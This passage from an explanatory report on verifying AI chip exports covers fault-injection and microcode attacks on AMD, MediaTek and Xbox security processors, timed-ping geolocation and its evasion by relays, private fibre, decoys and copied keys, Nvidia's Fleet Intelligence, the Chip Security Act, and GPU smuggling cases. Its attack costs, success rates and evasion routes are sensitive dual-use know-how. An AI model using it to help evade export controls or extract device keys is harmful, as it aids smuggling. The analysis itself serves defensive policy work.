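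The attack equipment cost about $195, more than half of it for test probes that avoided soldering. An experienced attacker could attack a new device in two to three hours. The attack extracted a secret unique to each CPU and used it to decrypt everything the TPM stored, including the keys to a disk encrypted with Microsoft's BitLocker. It needed the fault only once per CPU, and after that an attacker could repeat the decryption in about 15 minutes by reading the firmware chip.

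The CPU keeps this secret in an area that firmware cannot read but can use for encryption. On generations up to Zen 2, a design oversight let Jacob and colleagues recover the secret one byte at a time. This took at most 256 guesses for each of its 16 bytes, or 4,096 in total, instead of up to 2^128 for the whole secret at once. AMD fixed the oversight in Zen 3, but the researchers had the Zen 3 processor carry out the first step of its normal calculation and recorded the result, which was enough to derive the remaining keys. For the H100, it also matters what the processor that holds the device identity key will do with that key when running unauthorised code.

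The boot ROM in Zen 1 and its successor Zen+ mishandled data from the firmware chip, so an attacker who could rewrite that chip could run code on the security processor without injecting a fault. In some cases, rewriting the chip required only privileged software. AMD fixed the flaw in later generations but could not fix it in chips it had already sold.

Flaws like this are permanent because the factory builds the boot ROM's contents into the silicon. The boot ROM also runs before the chip loads anything else, so an update would load too late to change it, and the chip would use the flawed code to check the update's signature. A vendor can fix the flaw in the next version of the chip or change the keys that later firmware receives, but changing the keys doesn't help if the flaw exposes the device secret.

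A boot ROM with no programming errors can still be vulnerable to fault injection, and this weakness is often as permanent as a bug in the ROM would be. Jacob and colleagues expected that AMD would have to change the hardware or the boot ROM to stop their attack.

### Newer chips

In December 2025, the security team at Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, disclosed an attack on the boot ROM of the MediaTek Dimensity 7300, a phone chip. They chose it partly because TSMC makes it on an advanced 4-nanometre process, close to the one used for the H100. COIN360, a cryptocurrency data site, reports that the team could fire one electromagnetic pulse a second and that 0.1% to 1% of attempts succeeded. At those rates, the expected time to succeed is roughly 2 to 17 minutes. The chip was vulnerable to faults despite its small transistors, though a data-centre GPU may have stronger defences than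 a phone chip.

The other recent case involved an older chip with stronger protection. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of Markus Gaasedelen's attack on the 2013 games console. Gaasedelen needed two voltage glitches in the same start-up, one to skip the code that sets up memory protection and the other to make the chip run his code. This gave him access to the console's security processor and let him load unsigned code at every level. Gaasedelen says that Microsoft cannot patch the attack because it targets the boot ROM.

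According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One*, a fault injection campaign takes from about 100,000 to millions of restarts to find the right timing. At three seconds per restart, a million would take about 35 days. That would seriously hinder a thief with one stolen console, but a company that owns thousands of identical chips could shorten the search by testing many at once.

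### A false report without a fault

An attacker can also defeat a badly designed signature check without touching the hardware. CPU makers issue signed updates to microcode, the low-level code that controls how a CPU carries out its instructions. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, records that in February 2025 Google found an insecure hash function in AMD's check of those signatures. If someone can construct a second message with the same hash as the original, the original's signature is valid for both. The flaw allowed malicious microcode on machines using SEV-SNP.

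AMD's report identifies the installed microcode by a version number, which cannot show what the microcode does. A report could therefore be genuine even if the CPU no longer follows AMD's design. The result would be the same as a successful glitch, but with no equipment in the server and no waiting. A reliable software flaw makes p close to 1, and the Prover, who controls the machine, only has to load the update.

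Control of microcode can also expose keys. Unmitigated Risk lists a March 2026 case in which a researcher named Ermolov used this control to extract a root key for Intel's SGX from a Gemini Lake processor. Intel cannot replace that key in existing chips because it is stored in the fuses. Gemini Lake is a family of low-cost PC processors, so the result doesn't show that the same method works on Intel's server processors.

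Publishing a fix does not protect a verifier who keeps accepting unpatched machines. According to the same blog, researchers in 2022 found vulnerable SGX platforms that still had trusted status months after the flaws became public.

### What countermeasures do to the odds

Designers can make faults less likely to succeed, which lowers p, or slow the attacker down, which lowers r.

A glitch detector monitors the chip's voltage or internal timing and stops the chip when something looks wrong. Intel has added such circuits to its own security processor. An Nvidia patent describes circuits in separately powered parts of a chip that monitor one another's voltage. Buhren and Krachenfels consider that approach promising, but caution that a given detector may miss some glitches that cause errors. They add that securing the connection between the CPU and its voltage regulator would not be enough,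 because an attacker could replace the regulator. If the regulator were moved onto the chip, an attacker could still use electromagnetic pulses.

A chip can check a signature twice, so that an attacker has to fault both checks. If each fault succeeds independently with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability p². Programmers can also represent "valid" and "invalid" by long, very different bit patterns, so that one flipped bit cannot turn one into the other. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the same instructions on three processors from different manufacturers and using the majority result. They propose this mainly to guard against backdoors, but an attacker using faults would also have to corrupt the results of two of the three processors.

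Random delays move the check to an unpredictable moment, so a glitch set for a fixed time usually misses it. Attempt limits make the chip wait after each failure, or lock itself after a certain number of them.

The table applies these measures to the Zen 3 attack, where p is 6/4,653 and each attempt takes 3.14 seconds. The defences are hypothetical, and the figures show only their approximate effect.

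| Defence | Effect on p or r | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 41 minutes expected |
| Detector that catches 99 glitches in 100 | p falls to p/100 | 2.8 days expected |
| Second, independent check | p falls to p² | 22 days expected |
| Check moves at random among 500 possible moments | p falls to p/500 | 14 days expected |
| One-minute wait after each failure | r falls by a factor of 20 | 14 hours expected |
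| Permanent lock after 100 failures | r falls to zero after 100 attempts | 12% chance of success per chip |

These estimates are probably optimistic. The faults might not be independent, because one long disturbance could spoil both checks if they run close together. Random delays help less if the attacker can tell from outside when the check begins. Gaasedelen used power measurements and other signals from the console to time his glitches. An attacker might also cut the power before the chip records a failed attempt.

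Locking the chip has a further weakness against a Prover with many chips. If the company in Malaysia attacked all 4,096 of its GPUs under the table's 100-attempt limit, it could expect to break about 496 and lock the other 3,600. This would be a poor way to evade a registry, because the company would lose most of its GPUs and the authority would notice when they stopped answering. But if the chips shared a secret, the company would need to break only one, and attacking 36 would give it a 99% chance of doing so. A permanent lock would also disable the GPUs of honest operators whose firmware chips became corrupted.

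Defences in the boot ROM are hard to improve after the chip has shipped. *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element* (Hériveaux, 2022) describes attacks on successive versions of a Microchip security chip. Researchers defeated one version with a single laser fault in 2020 and the next with a double fault in 2021. Microchip then added countermeasures, and Hériveaux found three new vulnerabilities in other commands. Microchip had changed the ROM each time but kept the same circuit, whose memory remained vulnerable to lasers.

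## Linking a key to a place

Copying a key or glitching a chip takes equipment and skill. A company could hide where its chips are without doing either, because a GPU signs a challenge the same way in Shenzhen as in Kuala Lumpur, and Nvidia's attestation token has no field for location. Delay-based checks try to infer a chip's location from how long it takes to reply.

### From a reply time to a distance

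A landmark, which is a server at a known place, picks a nonce, notes the time and sends the nonce to the chip. The chip signs it and returns the signature. The landmark notes the time again and checks the signature against the chip's certificate. During that interval, the round-trip time (RTT), the message crossed the distance between them twice and the chip spent a while signing. If T is the processing time and v is the speed of the signal, the distance d satisfies

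d ≤ (RTT − T) / 2 × v.

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a reply takes 12 ms, including 2 ms for the chip to sign it. The signal travelled for 10 ms, or 5 ms each way, so the chip is at most 5 × 200 = 1,000 km from the landmark. Radio and satellite links can be faster than fibre, so a more cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed, and get a limit of 1,500 km.

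The landmark uses only its own clock, so the chip's clock doesn't need to be right. Nobody can predict the nonce, so the company can't prepare signatures in advance and store them near the landmark.

The formula gives a maximum distance, and the real distance is often much smaller because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. IAPS describes a packet from Moscow to New York that passed through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and covered 11,050 km instead of 7,500. It also reports an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. The formula turns 356 ms into a maximum of 35,600 km, which rules out nowhere on Earth because no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart. The method can therefore show that a signer is close when the reply is fast, but a slow reply gives almost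 no information about its location.

The verifier also has to choose a value for T, which it can't observe. If it subtracts 2 ms but the signer needs only 1 ms, the extra millisecond can cover signal travel, so the signer can be 100 km beyond the calculated limit. The safe value is the shortest time in which anyone holding the key could sign, or zero if the verifier can't estimate that time. With zero, the limits in the example rise to 1,200 km and 1,800 km. A chip that takes 200 ms to sign, give or take 10 ms, would make the result uncertain by about 1,000 km, so the check works best with a short signing step that always takes the same time.

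### Ruling out a country

An export-control authority only needs to know that a chip isn't in a forbidden country. IAPS treats this as a separate and easier problem than finding the chip's exact location. One landmark is enough to clear a chip if the nearest forbidden territory is farther from the landmark than the chip's maximum possible distance from it.

Suppose the authority puts a landmark in Kuala Lumpur to check the 4,096 GPUs that the company says are in Malaysia. Leaving aside disputed islands, the nearest Chinese territory is the southern tip of Hainan, about 1,900 km away. At the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal would take 12.7 ms to get there and back. The authority can therefore rule out China for every GPU that replies within 12 ms, without subtracting processing time. A round trip by fibre to a data centre in Johor, about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur, takes at least 3 ms, which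 leaves 9 ms for signing and poor routing.

Shorter distances are much harder to distinguish. The Russian exclave of Kaliningrad is about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland, and light takes 0.67 ms to make the round trip in a vacuum. A chip in Gdansk that takes 2 ms to sign could not reply that quickly, so the authority would have to rely on an assumed processing time or send an inspector.

IAPS suggests a few landmarks each for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are mostly far from restricted countries, and roughly one per major city or subregion in East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe. Based on some experiments with real ping times, it expects that many honest chips would fail the check if it assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, perhaps in more than half of cases. Closer landmarks would reduce that number.

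With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap. IAPS cites recent algorithms with a median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful, but notes that most research on locating remote equipment doesn't cover owners who try to deceive the verifier.

### Satellite positions and internet addresses

GPS is far more precise than timing, with errors of about 3 m in good conditions, but the chip would have to report its own position. A receiver calculates coordinates from satellite signals, and the chip signs whatever coordinates it gets. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them. IAPS cites one team that built such an attack for about $200, and another, from the University of Texas at Austin, that steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting it.

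GPS is also poorly suited to data centres. According to AI Frontiers, satellite signals often can't get through the walls. Receivers that resist fake signals usually need several antennas or other extra parts, and encrypted signals are mostly for military use.

An IP address, the number the internet uses to deliver data to a machine, is even easier to disguise. Databases match these addresses to places, but the owner of a chip in Shenzhen can make it appear to be in Malaysia by sending its traffic through a rented server there. IAPS mentions a researcher who fooled a related positioning method, based on nearby network equipment, for less than $120.

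A Prover can fake a satellite signal or an address with extra equipment, but to fake a short distance under a strict time limit, it would have to send a signal faster than light.

### Added delay and private fibre

A chip's owner can always delay its replies, for example by a few milliseconds. If the verifier estimates the chip's position from reply times to several landmarks, delaying every reply equally widens the possible area, and delaying them by different amounts can move the estimate. IAPS cites 2010 research in which such delays moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of avoiding detection.

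These tricks fail against a fixed time limit because a delayed chip misses it. But an honest operator with a bad connection misses it too, and a smuggler can blame the network, so someone has to find out why the chip was late.

Making replies faster is harder but possible. Telecoms companies lease out dark fibre, optical cable they have laid but are not using, and a private line avoids the detours and queues of the public internet. IAPS estimates the price at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or about $7,800 to $117,000 a month between Kaliningrad and Gdansk. A company that already leases such a line could add this traffic at almost no cost.

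A private cable can defeat a distance limit based on ordinary internet speeds, but not one based on the speed of light. Suppose a verifier finds that data in a region usually travels 100 km per millisecond. It would conclude from a 10 ms round trip that a chip is at most 500 km away, but a chip at the end of a straight private cable could be 1,000 km away. According to IAPS, the research literature mostly assumes that adversaries won't do this. If the verifier assumes the higher speed to be safe, more chips that are where they should be will fail the check.

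An attacker could also take over the landmarks and make them report false times. Research cited by IAPS found that an attacker who controls a third of the landmarks could shift an estimated location by about 700 km. Landmarks near the border give tighter limits on location, but if they are inside the rival country, its agents can easily reach them.

### Relays, decoys and copied keys

The time a reply takes measures the distance to whoever can use the key, not necessarily to the accelerator that does the work. In 2008, the security researcher Bryan Parno described the cuckoo attack. A user challenges the security chip in their computer to check whether the computer is safe, but malicious software forwards the challenge to a security chip in a machine the attacker owns and returns that chip's genuine reply. The TEE.fail researchers similarly presented an Nvidia attestation from another computer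 as their own.

The company in Malaysia could try this over a longer distance, using an ordinary server in Kuala Lumpur to forward the landmark's nonces to the real GPUs in Shenzhen. The landmark can detect this only if it times the reply. A path through a third place is never shorter than the direct path, and Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the round trip takes at least 25 ms by fibre or 17 ms in a vacuum, both well over the 12 ms limit.

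A time limit can't defeat relays over short distances. If the limit for Gdansk is loose enough to include Kaliningrad, a chip in Kaliningrad can pass as one in Gdansk. Within one data centre, a relay across a kilometre of fibre adds about 10 microseconds, too little for a verifier to determine from timing which server a GPU is attached to. The company could still pair an approved CPU in one building with a GPU in another.

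A decoy is a genuine chip that stays at the declared site and answers challenges correctly while the work happens elsewhere. If the authority challenged only one GPU per site, that GPU could be a decoy for the other 4,095. The authority can prevent this by challenging every chip in the registry, since each has its own key. But if the identity key is on a separate security chip, as with the Titan chips beside Google's accelerators, an owner might leave the security chips in Malaysia and ship the accelerators to China. An H100's identity key is on the same die as its processor, so the owner can't separate them.

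The company could also keep all 4,096 registered GPUs in Malaysia, so that every location result is correct, and train its model on smuggled GPUs that appear in no registry.

Copied keys defeat the check, since a server in Kuala Lumpur with the company's key file can answer in place of GPUs in Shenzhen. The server probably signs faster than a GPU would. If the landmark allows 2 ms for signing and the server needs almost none, it could be 200 km beyond the limit and still pass. The H100's attestation key alone would be enough to do this, at least for a while.

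Altered firmware that can use a GPU's key but not read it harms location claims less than workload claims, because the GPU itself still has to sign each nonce.

| What the company does | Who signs, and where | Caught by a 12 ms limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Relays challenges to GPUs in Shenzhen | The GPUs, 2,500 km away | Yes |
| Runs altered firmware on GPUs in Shenzhen, without extracting their keys | The GPUs, 2,500 km away | Yes |
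| Relays challenges to GPUs within the permitted distance | The GPUs, nearby but perhaps in another building or country | No |
| Leaves separate security chips behind and ships the accelerators | The security chips, in Malaysia | No |
| Trains on unregistered GPUs | The registered GPUs, in Malaysia | No |
| Runs copied keys on a local server | The server, in Malaysia | No |

A result also establishes a chip's location only at the moment of the reply. This is a minor weakness because moving 512 servers to another country takes days, and a challenge at a random time each day would detect their absence. Registered GPUs that stop answering are therefore the most likely sign of smuggling.

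### Cost and evidence

IAPS judged in 2024 that chipmakers could introduce location checks in software, and that setting up the system and maintaining it for several years would probably cost less than $1 million. According to Transformer, the institute later estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is at most $125 a year per GPU if the system covers 100,000 of them.

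Some of that cost may be avoidable. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 that used servers from Google Cloud Run, a service that rents out computing by the second, as landmarks. The demonstration supports the claim that existing GPUs can sign timed challenges and that existing cloud servers can measure the replies. An adversarial test is needed to determine whether the method would catch a company with a private cable or a copied key.

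The most recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. In it, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared methods by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They preferred a central system of timed pings, backed by physical inspections to follow up leads. They rated pings above other geolocation methods, inventory software, and inspections by mail or video, and expected pings to scale better than physical inspections.

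CSET describes the cost as feasible but "non-trivial". It expects the system to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. But it warns that the system has significant shortcomings that limit its value and that policymakers have paid too little attention to them. It recommends that one body be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales. It also recommends that a third party run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest, with certification from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls.

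IAPS is more optimistic, though it also concludes that even the best delay-based methods won't reliably catch adversaries who are willing to spend money. It compares these methods to a spam filter, which is useful although skilled senders get past it. The comparison is reasonable for the covertly adversarial company, which would have to keep up a consistent deception for thousands of chips and might make a mistake, but it is weak for a state, which may not mind being caught occasionally.

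The main practical limit is that a smuggler's chips don't have to respond. By the time an authority notices that a shipment has stopped responding, the shell company that bought it may have disappeared. Investigators can tell from the missing responses which chips to look for and who bought them, but not where the chips are. The chips can also keep working without responding.

### Supporters and critics

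CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends American legislation that would require checks on exported chips. The fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, quotes the bill as saying that it may not be read to require mechanisms that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing. This addresses a common fear among foreign customers, but it also means that a GPU in Shenzhen that does not respond to the checks could go on training models.

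Some of the critics' practical objections have weakened. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine.

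Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque infrastructure. Being inside a server is not a strong objection by itself, since a timed challenge can reach the chip through the server's network connection. The objection is stronger for data centres with no outside connection, for which CAIS Action Fund points to the bill's alternative of on-site audits.

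The same article makes a stronger argument, that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU that never leaves Singapore can train a model for a customer in China over the internet. Location checks can't detect this, so the US Commerce Department regulates remote access separately, under rules that came into force on 19 November 2026.

Tracking features also pose a commercial risk. Transformer describes the worry that foreign governments might distrust American chips with these features and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, although these suppliers remain far behind in quality and scale. China's complaints about the H20 show that some customers already have this suspicion.

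### What Fleet Intelligence signs

Nvidia's answer to smuggling is Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring large groups of GPUs. A small program called an agent runs on each server and sends data on temperature, power use, errors and software versions to Nvidia's cloud service. The owner can see all of its GPUs on a dashboard. Nvidia introduced the service in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026.

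In Nvidia's technical description, the GPU signs only its measurements. It does so when the agent requests them, "using on-device certificates based on NVIDIA root of trust". A certificate can't sign anything, so on Blackwell the attestation key must do the signing. Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service then checks the measurements, daily or on demand, and returns a pass or a fail.

A pass doesn't show where a chip is. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* represents location as a "compute zone", a label for machines in the same data centre, state or country. Version 1.1 of the guide instructs the owner to sort machines into zones by hand. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, the agent began assigning zones in version 1.4.1, and Nvidia removed the manual controls. The notes don't explain how the agent assigns them.

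Version 1.5 added signed inventory reports, which a regulator could easily misread. The owner can request a PDF that Nvidia signs with its own certificate. The signature shows that the report came from Nvidia's service and that nobody has changed it since. No GPU has signed the list of zones in the report, so any wrong zone in the database will also appear in the signed report.

The agent runs on a server that the owner controls. In Nvidia's *Architecture* document for the agent, data flows from the GPU through the driver and monitoring software to the agent, and then to the remote service. Nvidia mentions no landmark or timed reply along this path. If that is the whole system, the Malaysian company could run modified agents in Kuala Lumpur that relay the daily attestation requests to GPUs in Shenzhen, and the service would receive genuine signatures with false zones.

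Some evidence suggests that Nvidia also uses timing. In an earlier statement to Wccftech, the company described a "location verification technology" that helps indicate the country where a chip is operating. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service assesses location from server data and communication delays. Nvidia's documents on the agent don't confirm this. Version 1.5 added delay measurements for data arriving at the service, but Nvidia says they are for performance monitoring.

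Even if EconoTimes is right, the distance Nvidia measures depends on which message it times. Timing the agent's ordinary traffic would measure the distance to the server that runs the agent. To measure the distance to the GPU, Nvidia would have to time an exchange in which the GPU signs a fresh nonce. Its attestation service already uses a nonce and a signature, so Nvidia would need to add a clock and enough servers at known places.

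The service monitors GPUs from the older Hopper generation, such as the H100, but offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. If the company's 4,096 GPUs were H100s, the authority would get an inventory from Fleet Intelligence but no signatures from the GPUs.

### Nvidia's rule for foreign cloud providers

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would expand its export-control compliance programme to require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes the company's aim as "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". Martin adds that the change particularly affects Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore, which are also the subject of the new remote-access rules.

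CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool will verify which chips a provider has and where they are, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The company says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave neither a start date nor the method for verifying location during audits. Nvidia has not disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties either, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The number of GPUs the tool covers does not show how many diversions it would catch.

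The site checks may be the stronger half of the programme. An inspector who counts GPUs in a Malaysian data centre and challenges them there would defeat a relay, because the inspector can see which machine is replying. The challenge would also expose a file of copied keys, provided the inspector runs it on the GPU's own server with trusted equipment.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require such checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, Foster and others introduced a matching House bill. The original bill gave chipmakers 180 days to comply. Critics called this unrealistic because major chip redesigns take two to three years, but IAPS estimated that adding location checks to existing chips might take as little as six months.

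*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as is practicable with techniques feasible at the time.

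The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and Commerce chooses among them. Newsroom America lists facility inspections, "company attestations" and ping-based location signals. The attestations are presumably companies' own declarations, not statements signed by a chip. Commerce could therefore satisfy the law without measuring ping times.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, warns that Commerce could hold the bill's "periodic" audits on a predictable schedule. An owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment away, or bring missing GPUs back, before the inspectors arrive. Rehman would require random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. Timed challenges have an advantage here because a landmark can send one at any hour without warning.

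The bill was close to becoming law at the start of December 2026. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it to the final version. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that the negotiators made few changes and that people familiar with the talks expected the final text within days.

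Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it still has to pass this one, and the president has to sign it. If that happened by the end of the year and the one-year deadline stayed in the bill, Commerce would have until about the end of 2027 to impose the requirement. Eastland describes the act's requirement as a mechanism for either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so Commerce may have to decide whether Fleet Intelligence reports meet it.

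## Swapped, relabelled and counterfeit chips

Whichever mechanism the Commerce Department chooses, its officials will need a list of the chips that should be at each site, and the chips there will have to be the ones listed. Several companies handle a GPU between the foundry that makes its silicon and the data centre that runs it. At each stage, somebody could replace the chip, disguise it or copy its identity.

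### From the foundry to the data centre

In the table, a signature check means that a verifier sends the chip a nonce and checks the reply against the maker's certificates.

| Stage | Substitution | Does a signature check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Someone changes the circuit design before manufacture | No, because the maker certifies the altered chip as usual |
| Packaging and testing | Someone keeps a copy of the secret that the factory writes into the chip | No, because the copy signs exactly as the chip would |
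| Packaging and testing | Someone marks an older or rejected chip as an H100 | Yes, because it has no H100 certificate |
| Circuit board | Someone moves a separate security chip to another board | No, because the security chip still signs correctly |
| Server | Someone changes the labels and serial numbers | Yes, if the verifier compares the labels with the signed identity |
| Reseller | The buyer is a front for a customer in China | No, because the chip is genuine |
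| Data centre | The owner shows inspectors dummy servers | Yes, if the inspectors switch the servers on and challenge them |

A malicious design change is probably the hardest to find. Suppose someone alters the design of a chip's random-number generator so that it can produce only a million different device secrets. Each chip still creates its own secret, the maker certifies the matching public key, and every signature is valid. But anyone who knows about the change can compute the public keys for all million secrets and find the secret that matches a given chip's public key.

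Sabotage that limited chips to a million possible secrets would be easy to detect. Among 4,096 chips there are about 8.4 million pairs, so about eight pairs would share a key, and the duplicates would appear in a registry. With a thousand trillion possible secrets, duplicates would be very unlikely, but a state with enough computers could still try them all. Engineers would have to compare finished chips with the design to find that change.

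Chipmakers could also pay for closer supervision of the factory. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon describes a 2020 study of doing final programming and testing in isolated, secure rooms. The rooms would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. Infineon instead installs a key at the factory, and customers use the key to confirm that the chip is genuine before they take control of it. AI accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so their makers could afford the rooms more easily.

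A factory key does not show what has happened to a chip since it left the factory. Scott Best of Rambus, which designs security circuits, worries about chips that thieves remove from one system, rework and sell as new. Such a chip signs correctly because it is genuine. Maarten Bron of Keysight says that someone who extracts the identifiers from a discarded GPU could in theory use them to give another GPU a false history.

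### What smugglers did

American prosecutions in 2025 and 2026 are the best public evidence of how chips reach China, although most of their claims are still allegations. The most common method was to name a false buyer.

An August 2025 complaint concerns ALX Solutions, a small Californian company. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of the supposed buyers paid for the goods, and the money came from Hong Kong and China. In a November 2025 case, prosecutors allege "falsifying paperwork, creating fake contracts, and misleading U.S. authorities", according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025).

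The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announced an indictment alleging the same method on a larger scale, with more than $300 million of servers. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order of 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million. If each server held eight GPUs, that was 216 GPUs at about $35,000 each. The packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination, but prosecutors say a co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official soon afterwards that all 27 servers had gone to China.

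A signature check at the Los Angeles warehouse would not have flagged these servers, because they were genuine and their papers listed a country that needed no licence. A daily timed challenge would have revealed that they had been moved.

Checks on the buyer can work too. In the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, three defendants allegedly used Thai companies' names to order 750 servers for about $170 million. One defendant signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China. The seller thought it odd that nobody from the Thai company was copied on the emails, and the chipmaker tried but could not verify the end user in Thailand. The sale fell through, as did a later order for 500 servers.

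Chips can also change hands after a lawful sale. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), a CBS News investigation found that some American companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. Such deals are not necessarily illegal, but they make the original buyer's declaration less useful.

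Some smugglers disguised the hardware as well as the buyer. The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper in December 2025 in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. A Texan businessman and his company had pleaded guilty to exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s with falsified shipping papers. A separate complaint alleges that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". The export papers allegedly described the GPUs as generic computer parts.

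Relabelling a GPU does not change the key in its fuses, so a customs officer who could power up one of those GPUs and challenge it would learn its real model and identifier. In practice, however, officers see only the boxes. The Wire China, citing court documents from the same case, describes an order for 300 baseboards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, or eight GPUs per board. Smuggling a whole board keeps its GPUs together, so a later check that the original GPUs are still together would not show that they had moved.

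The most elaborate alleged deception involved servers from a company widely believed to be Super Micro, an American server maker that was not a defendant. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from March 2026, alleges that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that a shipping company repackaged servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. About $510 million worth allegedly went in a few weeks of spring 2025.

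The manufacturer's compliance staff and the Commerce Department both wanted to see the servers. According to the indictment, the defendants filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. Before the Commerce inspection, surveillance cameras filmed two people loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the replicas and their boxes.

One of the three defendants, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

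An inspector who compares serial numbers with a list would pass a dummy with the right sticker. An inspector who switches it on and sends a nonce would not. There is no need to test every server. If a fraction f of the servers are dummies, the chance that a random sample of n servers includes at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 10% of the Malaysian company's 512 servers were dummies, testing 20 would have about an 88% chance of exposing the fraud. If they were all dummies, testing one would be enough. But an eight-GPU server needs several kilowatts of power, which a warehouse may not be able to supply, and an owner can always say that a boxed server is waiting for installation.

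In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) considers site inspections effective but labour-intensive, and recommends them for high-risk exports. Avellar warns that video inspections are easier to fake, for example with AI-generated footage. The dummy servers show that owners can also deceive inspectors in person, which is a good reason for inspectors to test the hardware as well as look at it.

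The Justice Department's accounts of the ALX, Thai, Gatekeeper and Super Micro cases mention no copied keys or forged attestations. The smugglers didn't need them because, as far as these accounts show, nobody was asking for attestations from the chips. If the Commerce Department starts asking for them, some smugglers may turn to the attacks on keys that researchers have published, and others will probably keep using false buyers.

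### What a chip registry adds

A registry can link each GPU's certificate to its board and server, as well as recording the GPU's owner and declared site. For the Malaysian company, an entry might show that the GPU with a given identity key is on board 93 in server 214, that the server's CPU has a given certificate, and that the company declared the server at its Malaysian data centre on 3 March. The registry would also record when the GPU last replied and how quickly.

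The links to the board and the server make some substitutions visible. If a dealer moves one GPU from server 214 to another machine, the GPU's next report will come with a different CPU's certificate or different switches. If a separate security chip carries the identity, the registry entry has to include a second identifier from the accelerator itself. Otherwise, somebody could move the security chip to another accelerator and the entry would still match.

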